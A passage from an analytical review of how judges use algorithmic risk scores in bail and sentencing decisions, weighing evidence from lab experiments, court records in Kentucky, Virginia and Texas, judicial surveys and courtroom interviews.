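Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that participants in a study by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019) changed their prediction in only 7% of cases after receiving algorithmic advice. Green and Chen (2019) compared people who saw an algorithm's advice with people who did not. The advice made predictions more accurate, but people who saw it still did significantly worse than the algorithm alone, so they must often have departed from it when it was right. The advice also reduced false alarms for both black and white defendants, but its effect differed by race among high-risk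 defendants.

The 7% from the laboratory is not directly comparable to the 5.6 points from Dane County, because the laboratory figure counts every revised answer, whichever way it went, while the Dane County figure is a net shift.

In *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment*, Portela and colleagues (2024) tested a machine-learning version of RisCanvi on lay people recruited online, students, and professionals, some of whom worked with RisCanvi in Catalonia. Participants predicted whether someone leaving prison would commit a new crime and return within two years. Every group predicted more accurately with the algorithm's support, though not every gain was statistically significant.

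The researchers then held focus groups, in which the professionals said they did not want a fully automated system but saw a use for the algorithm in training, in making assessments more uniform, and in checking their own view of difficult cases. That last use is close to the opposite of deference, because the professional forms a view before consulting the algorithm. A focus group cannot show whether professionals would do this on a busy day.

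Even a perfect laboratory study would measure only how a score changes predictions, not how it changes judges' decisions. Suppose a judge detains people only when the risk seems to be above 40%. A score that raises the judge's estimate from 20% to 30% would be a large effect in an experiment but would not change the decision, while a much smaller increase from 38% to 42% would lead to detention. Researchers therefore can't work out how much a shift in predictions would change decisions unless they know the threshold judges use.

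The line also depends on things that laboratory participants never face. Wisconsin law lets a commissioner set cash bail only at the amount needed to bring the person back to court, so a high score for new crime is not supposed to raise it. Judges think about the victim, the seriousness of the charge and what will happen if they are wrong. Participants typically earn a small bonus for accuracy, and they see a tidy list of relevant facts, while judges get police reports, lawyers' arguments and the defendant's manner. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi add that some experiments told participants after each case whether they had been right, which judges seldom learn so quickly.

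Court decisions also involve other people, whereas a participant alone at a screen can't ask anyone questions and doesn't have to explain the decision. In Dane County, the commissioner ordinarily granted a signature bond if the prosecutor agreed to one. In those cases, the score could change the outcome mainly by first changing the prosecutor's mind, and the trial allowed for that because the prosecutor had the same printout. When the prosecutor's request differed from the printout's recommendation, the commissioner often asked why.

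## Court records before and after a tool arrives

Few courts will withhold scores at random, so most researchers use existing court records. They estimate what judges would have decided without the score by looking at other cases, such as those decided before the tool arrived, those that scored just short of a recommendation, or those randomly assigned to a different judge.

### Before and after a reform

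Kentucky has scored defendants since 1976, according to *Who decides*, an article from the Minneapolis Fed, so the tool was not new to its judges. In June 2011, a new state policy required them to consider the score and recommended that they not demand money bail from anyone at low or moderate risk.

Megan Stevenson compared more than a million Kentucky cases from before and after the change in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). Judges substantially altered the kind of bail they set, but the share of defendants released before trial rose only slightly, and both effects faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and new arrests before trial also rose. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) compare Kentucky with Virginia in a short brief and argue that the effects of such tools depend on how judges use them.

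A plain before-and-after comparison credits the reform with everything else that changed at the same time. The usual remedy, called difference-in-differences, is to subtract the change in a group that the reform did not touch:

influence = (change in cases that got a recommendation) − (change in cases that did not)

Albright applied this method to Kentucky. High-risk defendants got no new recommendation in June 2011, so any general shift in the courts should show up in their cases too. After subtracting the change in those cases, Albright found that judges made lenient decisions (those without money bail) 50% more often for low- and moderate-risk defendants, in relative terms rather than percentage points.

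Some of that 50% may come from judges who had ignored the scores before the policy made them look. Albright estimated that judges were already using the risk levels in about 80% of cases, and adjusted for the rest. After that adjustment, the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40% for defendants near the top of the moderate band. Another check used people facing minor charges who had no risk factors. A score gives a judge no new information about them, yet lenient decisions rose by about 15 percentage points.

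Albright's large effect and Stevenson's small one are compatible because they are effects on different outcomes. A defendant who would have paid a modest bail and gone home now goes home without paying, which changes the bail decision but not the jail population. The periods also differ. Albright's data stop in 2013, and judges have more time to return to old habits in a longer series.

Travis County, Texas, adopted a risk score abruptly, which allowed a tighter comparison. In *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, Sloan, Naufal and Caspers compared defendants booked just before the change with those booked just after it. Judges released more people without a financial condition and detained fewer, and poor defendants appear to account for most of the difference. Violent reoffending before trial did not rise, though non-violent reoffending may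 have risen slightly. *An assessment of racial disparities in pretrial decision-making using misclassification models* (Hochstedler Webb, Riley and Wells, 2023) reports that the fall in detention began to shrink after only a few months, so data from the first quarter alone would overstate the effect.

### One point either side of the line

Sloan and colleagues used a date as their dividing line. More often researchers use a cut-off in the score itself, a method called regression discontinuity. Someone one point below a cut-off differs little from someone one point above it, except that only one of them gets the recommendation. Researchers fit a line to the decisions on each side and measure the jump where the two lines reach the cut-off:

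influence at the cut-off = average decision just below it − average decision just above it

The best-documented example comes from sentencing, where a judge decides the punishment after conviction. In the 1990s Virginia abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crime. To free up prison beds, it set a goal of keeping a quarter of nonviolent offenders out of jail or prison. A state commission built a risk tool for people convicted of drug, theft or fraud felonies, and courts across the state began using it in July 2002.

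A probation officer or prosecutor fills in the worksheet after the conviction. If the score is below the cut-off, a ticked box on the cover sheet recommends an alternative punishment, which means probation or, for someone facing prison, possibly a shorter time in jail. To see the score itself, a judge has to look through the worksheets.

Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges sent people just below the cut-off to jail or prison 6 percentage points less often than people just above it, and gave them sentences about 23% shorter. According to the online appendix to the final article (Stevenson and Doleac 2023), the difference in sentence length is about 1.75 months, on an average sentence of 10.7 months.

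The method fails if officials adjust the points to move someone over the cut-off. Stevenson and Doleac checked whether scores clustered beside the cut-off and whether defendants' age, race or criminal record changed suddenly there. They found neither, although the scores are unevenly distributed, which makes clustering harder to detect.

A jump like this is about the strongest evidence of deference that court records can provide. People whose scores differ by one point pose almost the same risk, so judges who weighed each case for themselves would give them similar sentences on average. But Virginia judges must explain in writing any sentence outside the state's guidelines, and the ticked box makes a lenient sentence count as within them. Some judges may have followed the box to avoid writing an explanation, whatever they thought of the score.

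Sentencing guidelines have a similar effect even without a risk score. Albright cites Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012), who used arithmetic mistakes in guideline calculations as a natural experiment. Sentences moved with the mistaken recommendations, and the facts of the cases could not explain this.

In Virginia, too, judges agreed with recommendations more often than the recommendations changed their decisions. When an alternative punishment was recommended, judges followed the recommendation in 44% of cases. At the cut-off, the recommendation changed the choice between custody and no custody in a net 6 cases out of 100. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the second leaves out people whom judges moved from prison to a short jail term. Still, many of the 44% would probably have been treated leniently without the recommendation.

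The records also don't show whose decision changed. About 2% of Virginia's felony convictions came from jury trials and 10% from trials before a judge alone. The rest came from guilty pleas, often with a sentence already agreed. The prosecutor could see the risk result while negotiating. About 30% of the defendants who seemed eligible for the tool had no risk assessment on file. Commission staff told the researchers that officials were more likely to skip the assessment when a plea deal had fixed the sentence.

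### Virginia's sentences overall

Regression discontinuity measures the effect only on people near the cutoff. To find the overall effect, Stevenson and Doleac compared eligible with ineligible defendants before and after July 2002. The tool was meant to reduce imprisonment, but imprisonment of nonviolent offenders did not change, and neither did average sentence length.

The form never recommended a harsher sentence for anyone, but judges evidently treated the missing tick as advice too. Sentences fell by roughly 7% for the fifth of defendants with the lowest predicted scores and rose by about 10% for the fifth with the highest.

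Virginia's separate tool for sex offenders could raise the top of the recommended sentencing range but not lower it. People who scored just above its first cut-off got sentences about 34% longer than those just below it. Yet sentences for rape fell by about 24% overall after the tool arrived, because judges shortened sentences for low scorers by more than they lengthened them for high scorers. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that a low score helped judges defend a lenient sentence that might later look like a mistake, an explanation that several judges had offered them.

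Reshuffling nonviolent offenders did not reduce crime, although it should have if the score had given judges new information. The share of eligible defendants convicted of a new felony within three years rose by about one percentage point, but the increase is statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis. In the published article, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) report no detectable gain in public safety.

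One reason may be that the score ranked defendants' risk poorly. Its AUC among these defendants was 0.579, where 0.5 is no better than chance. A machine-learning model that Stevenson and Doleac built from much richer data reached only 0.591, so a better tool was probably not available. Judges also seemed to use the score less over the years, and the researchers infer that judges did not find it useful.

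### Who gains when judges depart

Age counted for more than almost anything else in the Virginia score. Being under 30 added 13 points, while five or more earlier spells in prison or jail added nine. Judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for leniency, so following the score meant going against their usual practice.

The tool changed judges' decisions about young defendants only a little. After it arrived, defendants under 23 became 4 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison, relative to older ones. The researchers estimate that the increase would have been 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation.

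The appendix to the final article compares defendants who had the same risk score, the same guideline sentence and the same judge:

| Defendant | Sentence, other things equal |
|---|---|
| Under 23 | about 23% shorter |
| Woman | about 12% shorter |
| Married | about 8% shorter |
| Unemployed | about 7% shorter |
| Black | about 13% longer |

Youth and unemployment both add points to the score, and judges seem to have partly offset those points. The score does not include race. Information that judges had but the database lacks might explain part of the 13% difference, but the difference remains when the researchers control for their own risk estimate, which includes race.

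Stevenson and Doleac found no change in racial disparities across the state after the tool arrived, though they could not rule out a moderate increase. But disparities grew in the courts where judges responded most to the tool. Black defendants there had higher scores on average, and judges were also more willing to overlook a high score when the defendant was white.

Other researchers have found the same pattern in pre-trial detention. Hochstedler Webb and colleagues report that Copp and colleagues (2022) found no fall in detention after a tool was introduced, and that when judges overrode it, they tended to favour white defendants and punish Black and Latino ones. A court's decisions could therefore be less equal than the tool's recommendations, even if the tool were neutral.

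Hochstedler Webb and colleagues studied Prince William County, Virginia, where 17 judicial officers ruled on 1,990 defendants between 2016 and 2019. According to the researchers' reconstruction, the state's pre-trial tool recommended detention for 13% of the defendants, but the courts detained 52%. So at least 39% of the rulings went against the tool, nearly all towards detention. The tool recommended detention for 19% of Black defendants and 7% of white defendants, while the courts detained 60% and 45% respectively.

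The researchers also estimate that the courts wrongly detained 51% of Black defendants and 40% of white ones. Those figures deserve less weight than the counts, because the data contain no record of who later missed court or offended again. The researchers used a statistical model to infer these outcomes from the tool's recommendation, the ruling and facts about the defendant.

The wider evidence on race is thinner than these examples suggest. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 2024 review by Lawson and colleagues of 21 articles, which found little sign that risk tools affect racial and ethnic groups differently but complained that there were few good studies.

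### Whether the departures are mistakes

If judges depart from the score because they know better, its weak influence is a good thing. Researchers can test whether judges do know better using records from courts that assign cases at random, because judges there get similar defendants and differ only in how they treat them.

Suppose a strict judge releases 700 of 1,000 defendants, and 105 of those released miss court or are arrested again. A lenient judge with 1,000 similar cases releases 900, and 165 of them fail in one of these ways. If the lenient judge releases everyone the strict one would, the extra 200 people account for the extra 60 failures. Their failure rate is 30%, twice that of the people both judges would release. The comparison doesn't measure the risk of the 100 people neither judge would release.

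Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) used random assignment in this way, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the results. Judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% at nearly the same rate as defendants with a predicted risk of 48%. Stricter judges detained extra defendants from across the risk range rather than concentrating on the riskiest. In simulations, a machine-learning model making the decisions could have cut crime by up to 24.7% or jailing by up to 41.9%.

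None of those judges had seen the researchers' model, so they were not overriding it. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) studied judges who did have a tool's recommendation and often overrode it. About 90% of them did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most were no better than chance at choosing which recommendations to override. About six of the 62 judges improved on the tool.

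To find out what the better judges were doing, the researchers collected details that the tool did not use from the case reports. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the better judges were less likely to release people whose cases had aggravating circumstances or involved violence against an adult. The weaker judges were more likely to detain people with an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of misconduct before trial. They also overreacted more to striking events, such as a publicised crime. The better group included few judges, so these differences are only suggestive.

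Angelova and colleagues judge an override by what the released person does next, which suits bail, where judges must by law consider only risk. Stevenson and Doleac doubt that judges do so. They expect that reluctance to jail teenagers affects bail decisions too, and that earlier researchers have therefore mistaken some deliberate leniency for bad prediction. The two sides agree on what judges did, but not on whether overriding the tool to release a risky 19-year-old is an error.

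Averages also conceal how much judges differ. *Judging Risk*, by Garrett and Monahan, used Virginia's sentencing records and found that judges' use of the tool varied widely. Some of this variation may reflect a lack of alternatives to jail rather than distrust of the score. Research by Garrett and colleagues (2019), cited by Stevenson and Doleac, suggests that judges are more likely to keep low-risk offenders out of jail if the county offers an alternative, such as mental health treatment.

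### How modest the effect is

The broadest pooled estimate comes from Viljoen and colleagues (2019), who combined 22 observational studies of what happened when courts and other agencies adopted risk tools. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report odds ratios of 0.63 for incarceration and 0.85 for reoffending. An odds ratio multiplies the odds, not the percentage, so a ratio of 0.63 would lower the share of defendants jailed from 50% to about 39%, or from 20% to about 14%.

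Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call these reductions small, though eleven points out of fifty is substantial. The better reason for caution is that the studies are weak. More than half had a serious risk of bias, and Viljoen and colleagues themselves rated the strength of the evidence as low. Places that adopt a risk tool often do so as part of a drive to reduce imprisonment, and such studies count the effect of the whole drive as the effect of the tool.

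Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from this and the later work that risk tools have had "at most modest effects" on pre-trial and sentencing decisions. They also see no sign of over-reliance, because judges often depart from recommendations and, in Virginia, followed them less over time. Both conclusions are reasonable readings of the average results, but they go further than the studies can support.

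The review calls the effects "modest" partly because it treats the Dane County trial as a null result, although the printout did change decisions there. In Virginia, the average effect was zero, but some people received shorter sentences and others longer ones. The review also leaves out Albright, Sloan and colleagues, and Copp and colleagues. Albright's estimate of 30 to 40% would have been hard to call modest. The review was not meant to be exhaustive, and it drew on targeted searches, citations and its authors' knowledge of the field.

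The evidence that judges do not over-rely on scores is weaker still, because a high rate of departures does not show that judges think for themselves in the remaining cases. American judges mostly depart from lenient recommendations, so the records give much less evidence of whether they resist harsh ones. Three findings suggest over-reliance, because in each one decisions changed more than the information about the defendant did. When judges facing re-election followed more recommendations to detain, misconduct before trial barely changed. Decisions jumped at Virginia's cut-off, and judges became more lenient towards Kentucky defendants whose low risk was already obvious.

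The tools in these studies were also advisory, and judges faced little penalty for ignoring them. Stevenson and Doleac expect a tool to be a poor way to achieve reform unless judges face a real penalty for departing from it. Albright's review of earlier work includes a case where the recommendation seems to have had far more influence. Hausman (2024) found that the US immigration enforcement agency released 50% fewer people after its tool stopped recommending release, though the agency had changed the tool's predictions at the same time.

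Dyevre and Shahvaroughi acknowledge that good studies cover only a few tools, overwhelmingly in the United States. Their review includes pre-trial, sentencing and parole decisions but not protection orders or prison leave, and the behaviour of American judges is a doubtful guide to either. A bail judge who overrides a tool usually does so to detain someone the tool would release, which is safer for the judge's reputation. Spanish police officers could also depart from VioGén's automatic level only towards caution, by raising it, but they hardly ever did.

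## Surveys of what judges say they do

Court records show how judges ruled, but not whether they trusted, understood or even read the risk score. Researchers have mostly tried to find out by asking them. A judge's answer is good evidence of what the judge thinks of the score, but poorer evidence of whether it affected the ruling, because the judge would have to know how he or she would have ruled without it.

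### Judges who use the PSA

*What Do Criminal Justice Professionals Think About Risk Assessment at Pretrial?* (DeMichele and colleagues, 2019) reports a web survey in 30 American jurisdictions that had adopted the PSA. The foundation behind the tool supplied at least one contact in each jurisdiction, and the contacts named colleagues who worked with it. The reported response rate of 72% is a share of the people named, not of all the judges in those courts. The researchers dropped 21 people in administrative or other roles, which left 150 respondents, including 42 judges. Most respondents worked in places that had used the PSA for a year or less.

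| | Judges (42) | Prosecutors (17) | Defenders (12) | Pre-trial staff (79) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always or often agree with the recommendation | 63% | 31% | 42% | 77% |
| The PSA always or often informs their decision or request | 79% | 41% | 42% | not asked |
| Think the local grid releases too many people | 13% | 59% | 0% | 10% |
| Think the local grid detains too many people | 8% | 6% | 50% | 18% |

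No judge reported always agreeing with the recommendation. The 63% all chose "often", and the other 37% chose "sometimes". The 79% comes from a separate question, "How often does the PSA inform your release/bail decision", to which 31% answered "always" and 48% "often". So at least 16% of the judges said the PSA always or often informs their decisions but that they only sometimes agree with it. These judges evidently count a recommendation as informing their decision even when they read it and reject it.

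Esthappan summarises the 79% as judges who always or often made decisions consistent with the recommendations. The survey doesn't support that claim, because nobody asked the judges how often their rulings matched the recommendations.

### The same tool in one county's records

Bechtel, Grodensky and colleagues (2024), in *Examining Adherence to the Public Safety Assessment and Release Conditions Matrix*, analysed records of 8,486 cases from 2017 and 2018, roughly the same period as the survey. The cases came from a large county in the south-eastern United States that had recently adopted the PSA. Judges' decisions matched the recommendation of pre-trial staff in 53% of cases. The county may not be among the 30 surveyed.

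The survey figures of 63% and 79% are shares of judges, while 53% is a share of cases, so comparing them doesn't show that judges exaggerate. A judge who agrees in 53 cases out of 100 could fairly answer "often" or "sometimes", since neither word has a fixed meaning.

Little of the agreement was more than would be expected by chance. Staff recommended detention for 78% of people, while judges detained 39%. If the judges had detained people at that rate without regard to the recommendations, 44% of their decisions would still have matched. In 91% of departures, judges released someone whom staff wanted to detain, the reverse of the pattern in Prince William County.

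Some of that disagreement was probably with the staff rather than the tool, because the county's grid contains no recommendation to detain and staff who recommended detention were going beyond it. Agreement also varied with the score, from 46% for people who scored 2 for risk of missing court to 70% for those who scored 6. A single survey question about how often a judge agrees cannot show these differences.

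Torres, Vaughn and Williams (2025) also found many departures from risk scores in 330 virtual detention hearings in one New Jersey courtroom. These cases are not typical, because judges there consider detention only if a prosecutor asks for it.

### Virginia's judges on their own tool

Survey answers and records can be compared more directly in Virginia, because both concern the same tool in the same courts. For *Judging Risk*, Garrett and Monahan mailed a short anonymous questionnaire to all 161 of the state's circuit judges between November 2017 and January 2018, with a covering letter from the chief justice. Eighty-five (52.8%) replied, a high rate for judges.

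Eight in ten judges surveyed thought that a sentence for a drug or property offence should reflect the offender's risk of committing another crime as well as the seriousness of the current offence. About half said they always or almost always considered the risk score before sentencing such an offender, and about a third said they usually did. To judge the risk, roughly half said they relied equally on the tool and their own experience, and a third said they relied mainly on experience.

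The judges' comments showed more disagreement than those figures. One judge called the tool useful within the general sentencing scheme. Another reported paying very little attention to the worksheets and added, "I also don't go to psychics."

In the state's records for the 2016 fiscal year, 42% of offenders whom the tool rated low risk received an alternative to the prison or jail term in the guidelines. The rate for individual judges ranged from 7% to 85%. A judge at either end of that range could truthfully say they consider the score in every case. A judge's claim to have "relied equally" is harder to reconcile with the records, because the recommendation changed the choice between custody and no custody in a net 6 out of 100 cases at the cut-off. That estimate rests on older cases, however.

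One judge surveyed supported the tool because its purpose is to reduce recommendations of incarceration, not increase them. The judge was right about the form's purpose, but Stevenson and Doleac found that sentences for the highest scorers rose by about 10%. A judge who sees only his or her own cases, one at a time, could hardly notice a shift of that size.

### Opinions and choices from the same judges

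For *What are Judges' Views of Risk Assessments*, Jonnson and Viljoen (2020) emailed 2,450 members of two judges' associations about risk tools in pre-sentence reports, the background reports that courts receive before sentencing. Only 9.2% responded, and the researchers could use 170 replies (6.9% of those emailed), 64 of them from Michigan. With so few responses, the sample may consist largely of judges who already had strong views on the subject.

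Most of the judges (56%) said a tool's result should get "moderate" emphasis in deciding where to place an offender, while 27% said "minimal" and 12% said "substantial". Half thought it should count for less than a clinician's opinion, and 8% thought it should count for more. Ninety-four judges also wrote comments. The most common point in favour was that a tool supplies more information, and the most common objection was doubt about its validity.

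In a Canadian survey from 2005 that Jonnson and Viljoen cite, only 21% of judges wanted pre-sentence reports to include the result of a standardised risk tool. In Jonnson and Viljoen's own survey, 81% approved of using risk tools at sentencing. The questions differed, and it may be easier to approve of a tool in general than to ask for one in every report. Attitudes may also have changed in the fifteen years between the surveys, and the later sample was almost entirely American.

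The judges then read about a fictional teenager who had pleaded guilty to a theft of under $5,000. The researchers randomly varied whether the case description included many risk factors or few, and whether it mentioned a risk assessment tool and its rating. After the researchers excluded judges who had misread the case, 139 remained.

For the teenager with many risk factors, 56% of judges who saw a rating favoured a group home or custody, compared with 49% of those who did not see one. The difference is not statistically significant, but the groups were so small that the margin of error is about 25 points either way. The experiment would have missed an effect several times as large as the one in Dane County.

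The rating had a clearer effect on the programmes judges recommended. With the rating, 96% of judges recommended intensive support or treatment for the high-risk teenager, compared with 79% without it. However, the test of whether the rating's effect depended on the teenager's risk level fell just short of statistical significance. Recommendations also varied less when judges saw the rating, much as bail amounts did in Dane County.

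Two features of the design probably weakened any effect. The account listed the risk factors, so judges could work out the rating themselves. The judges had also just answered a series of questions about risk tools, so those who saw no rating may have assumed that one existed.

### Newer surveys, and the missing prosecutors

Two American surveys from 2025 also used invented cases. *Multi-study examination of criminal-legal professionals' use of risk assessments in pretrial decision-making* (Knes, Lowder and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 146 people who work in criminal justice and found that giving them structured guidelines did not change how likely they were to release someone without conditions. The absence of a defence lawyer at the hearing and a traditional bail system each made release less likely. Only 8.3% of the respondents, about a dozen people, were judges, so the results mostly describe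 how lawyers and pre-trial officers imagine a judge's decision.

Rodriguez, Lowder and Frye (2025), in *Risk Perception and Risk Communication*, surveyed 298 judges, pre-trial officers, prosecutors and defence lawyers. According to Rodriguez, each respondent read a case with a risk level and was randomly assigned to see either a single probability of misconduct or a range. Because every respondent saw a risk level, the study can compare ways of presenting risk but cannot show whether seeing a risk level made a difference.

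Prosecutors are a small minority of respondents in these surveys. The PSA survey included 17, and the survey by Knes and colleagues included about 20. *Perceptions of Pretrial Risk Assessment* (Terranova and colleagues, 2020) also included prosecutors, alongside judges, defence lawyers and pre-trial officers.

That gap matters because prosecutors' requests seem to have a large influence on bail. The 17 prosecutors in the PSA survey said they rarely or never brought up the tool when it recommended release, but nearly half said they would mention it when it recommended detention. Seventeen people are too few to establish whether this holds more widely, but if it does, judges hear about the score from prosecutors mainly when it is unfavourable to the defendant.

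All these surveys took place in North America, and none of them covers VioGén or RisCanvi.

### Why the answers and the rulings differ

Some of the difference arises because people are bad at identifying what influences their decisions. In the PSA survey, 88% of judges rated criminal history as very or extremely important to a release decision, and 15% rated the lawyers' arguments that highly. Yet when Ebbesen and Konecni observed judges in San Diego, the prosecutor's request influenced decisions far more than the defendant's record did. The two studies cover different courts and decades, and judges may not think of a request for a particular bail amount as an argument. Even so, a judge who grants most requests because they seem reasonable will remember the reasons rather than the request.

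Judges also have a professional reason to answer as they do. The law expects them to consider a score without being bound by it, and most say they do this. They report agreeing with the tool often but not always, giving it "moderate" emphasis, or treating it as an aid to judgment. These answers may be accurate, but they are also the ones judges are expected to give, so the surveys can't show whether judges behave this way. Garrett and Monahan offered anonymity, which protects judges from embarrassment but doesn't stop them from overestimating their own independence. The foundation that developed the PSA sent respondents a reminder in the last week of that survey, which may also have put some pressure on them to answer favourably.

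The remaining difference arises even when judges answer accurately. Judges who would have released the same people without the PSA can truthfully say that they often agree with it and that their rulings are consistent with it, so neither answer measures the PSA's influence.

### What judges can report well

Surveys are much better at showing what judges think and know about a tool. A third of the judges in the PSA survey saw a loss of discretion as a weakness of the local grid, and 45% saw no weakness in the grid. Among defenders, 82% thought the PSA and the grid contributed to racial disparities at least sometimes, compared with 17% of judges. Court records don't contain this disagreement, which probably affects how hard a defender will press a judge to set the recommendation aside.

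Surveys can also show that judges don't know a tool well. About two in ten Virginia judges were less than familiar with a tool that the whole state had used for fifteen years. Garrett and Monahan link this to an almost complete lack of training. For *The Intuitive-Override Model* (2021), DeMichele, Comfort and colleagues interviewed judges who used the PSA and found that they did not fully understand it either. Such findings can at least help to distinguish judges who ignore a score because they don't know the tool from those who have considered it and distrust it.

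Judges also know their local circumstances. Seven in ten in Virginia rated the treatment and other alternatives available to them as less than adequate, and three-quarters said that having more alternatives would change how they sentenced. Garrett and Monahan checked this against data on mental health and drug treatment in each district, and found that judges used alternatives to jail more where there was more treatment. Districts with more treatment may differ in other ways, but the judges' stated reason is consistent with their recorded behaviour.

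Six in ten Virginia judges thought that judges would grant more alternatives to low-risk offenders if a proposed rule made them write down a reason for each refusal. Two-thirds opposed the rule, and several complained of the time it would take. If the six in ten are right, judges refuse some alternatives partly because they don't have to explain why.

Because the Virginia survey was anonymous, Garrett and Monahan could not match judges' answers to their sentencing decisions. They could not tell, for example, whether the judge who mentioned psychics was the one who gave alternatives to 7% of low-risk offenders or the one who gave them to 85%.

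## Interviews and courtroom observation in bail courts

Esthappan interviewed judges and later observed them in court. Unlike a questionnaire, an interview lets a judge who answers "often" explain which cases kept the answer from being "always". A researcher who then watches the same judge in court can sometimes check that explanation.

Between July 2022 and July 2023, Esthappan interviewed 27 judges in four large urban counties, identified only as Northwest, Midwest, South and West. They made up 44% of the 61 judges then assigned to pre-trial hearings there, a high share for a group that seldom talks to researchers. Esthappan also interviewed 11 pre-trial officers, 18 public defenders and 17 prosecutors, and watched 50 hours of hearings, all in the Midwest county. The interviews with lawyers and officers serve only as background, and the findings quote only judges, so readers cannot compare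 a judge's account with that of the prosecutor in the same courtroom.

In the interviews, the same judge would rely on a score in one case and disregard it in another, whereas Esthappan had expected judges either to welcome scores or to dismiss them. Esthappan therefore labelled each passage by the pressure the judge described (caseload, the law or politics), and then by whether it concerned that pressure, the judge's opinion of scores or the judge's use of them. One person did all the labelling, and someone else might have labelled the passages differently.

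### Judges short of time

Before a hearing begins, these judges have only the police account of the arrest. Judge Smith (the surnames are apparently pseudonyms) gets the police reports as each case comes up. In three of the four counties, judges complained of a shortage of public defenders. Many defendants therefore had no lawyer to give the judge further facts. Judge Johnson had championed risk assessment in his court for a similar reason. He saw the score as neutral information between two people arguing opposite sides.

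Judge Williams trusted the score less because some of the information behind it came from defendants themselves and the criminal record might be incomplete. She still used it, but mainly when it was very high or very low, since all she could learn from a middling score was that the person was much like everyone else.

Judge Brown described two ways of using risk scores. When he has time, he reads the file to find out what produced a high score, then decides whether he agrees with it. When he has just run into court, he turns straight to the score and uses it to guess whether the prosecutor will ask to hold the person. If the prosecutor probably won't, he has one less thing to worry about. The first approach is roughly what the law expects of a judge. In the second he is deferring, though partly to the prosecutor, because he uses the score to predict the prosecutor's request.

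If other judges work like Brown, a score should influence their decisions more on a crowded day than on a quiet one. The Utah trial is a reason for caution, since the PSA changed the decisions of judges with very thin files about as much as it changed those of the commissioner in Dane County, although a thin file puts a different kind of pressure on a judge than a full courtroom does.

### Charges that outweigh the score

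Most of the judges thought it acceptable to set a score aside when it did not match how serious they considered the charge. They did this both to impose stricter conditions and to impose more lenient ones. Judge Garcia described a 62-year-old charged with possessing about a tenth of a gram of crack. A long criminal record had produced a high score, and staff recommended the strictest conditions or electronic monitoring. She refused because she considered the record outdated and the offence trivial.

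She objected just as much to low scores that left out victims, weapons and juvenile records. Her main example was guns with extended magazines, which hold more ammunition than usual. She called them "straight up killing machines".

Several months after that interview, Esthappan watched Garcia in court. She heard six cases in half an hour, using the same script as other judges. The defendant in the seventh faced a felony battery charge involving an extended magazine and had a low risk score. His public defender was citing the score to argue for release when Garcia interrupted and ordered detention. She reminded the court of the weapon and said the nature of the charge outweighed the score.

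An agreement rate would count this only as one override. The interview gives her reason, and the hearing shows that it was not just something she told a researcher. This is still one case, which Esthappan chose because it illustrated the point. Esthappan doesn't report how often she or anyone else departed from a low score.

Esthappan reads such rulings as judges applying their own moral views of particular charges, which risk tools are supposed to replace. That is plausible, but Garcia also knew something relevant that the score left out. In the override study by Angelova and colleagues, the few judges who outperformed the algorithm were less likely than others to release people accused of violence against an adult. Outcome data are needed to test whether a rule that a judge describes in an interview, such as one about guns, is a good one.

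Judge Miller trusted the score over gut feeling for defendants the judge was already going to release on recognizance, meaning on a promise to return and without bail. In other cases, Miller treated the score as a guide and departed from it when it did not match the case. Taken literally, this means Miller follows the score most closely when the decision is already made. Such cases raise the agreement rate even though the score did not influence the decision.

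### A score as cover

Judge Hall told Esthappan that he sometimes uses a score as a "justification to do something that a victim doesn't want us to do". If a victim wants the accused detained and Hall intends to release him, Hall explains that the assessment predicts success and that the statute requires him to set bond accordingly. He may be using the score only to explain a ruling he would have made without it.

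Most hearings that Esthappan observed began with a stock statement by the judge that a "statistically validated risk assessment" guided the day's decisions. When judges departed from the score, they said they were ruling "despite" it and briefly remarked on the case. Because one of these phrases could accompany any ruling, a researcher would learn little about the score's influence by counting mentions of it in transcripts.

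Judges want protection from criticism because they get blamed for releases that lead to harm but not for needless detentions. In the South and West counties they stand for re-election. Judge Jones's worst nightmare was to release someone who then hurt somebody, and judges in the South county described a rule, named after the local newspaper, of avoiding any decision that could appear in it the next day. Needless detentions don't make the news. A detained person can't prove that he would have come back to court and stayed out of trouble, and researchers can't count these mistakes either, because nobody can observe what he would have done if released.

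| | The score was low | The score was high |
|---|---|---|
| The judge releases someone who then commits a crime | The judge can point to the score | The judge went against a written warning |
| The judge detains someone who would have done no harm | Nobody finds out | Nobody finds out |

Albright puts this idea into a model of Kentucky judges, who weigh the chance of misconduct against what a bad release and a detention would each cost them. In simplified form, if p is the judge's estimate of the chance of misconduct, B the cost to the judge of a release that goes wrong, and C the cost of detaining someone, the judge releases when

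p × B < C, which is the same as p < C / B

Suppose a failed release is four times as bad for a judge as a detention. The judge then releases anyone whose risk seems to be below 25%. If the judge can partly blame a lenient recommendation, so that a failed release is only 2.5 times as bad, the threshold rises to 40%. A defendant whose risk the judge puts at 30% is now released, although the judge's view of the defendant has not changed. If a high score instead makes a failed release five times as bad, the threshold falls to 20%. This judge could truthfully tell an interviewer that scores never change his or her view of a defendant.

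Albright explains that the Kentucky legislature could take part of the blame for a bad release because it had written the recommendation. Judges who served populations with more Black defendants responded less to the lenient recommendations. Albright suggests that these judges may have expected less political protection, but the data are not enough to confirm this motive.

Esthappan concludes that judges use scores to justify punitive decisions, but the quotations support a less one-sided claim. Hall used a score to defend leniency, Brown used one to identify people whom the prosecutor would not try to hold, and Garcia detained a man despite his score. As the table shows, judges need little justification to detain someone. Any push towards harshness should come from high scores, which make a release harder to defend, but none of the judges quoted describes detaining someone for that reason.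 The interviews do establish that judges cite scores only when they find them useful.

### A county where nobody mentioned blame

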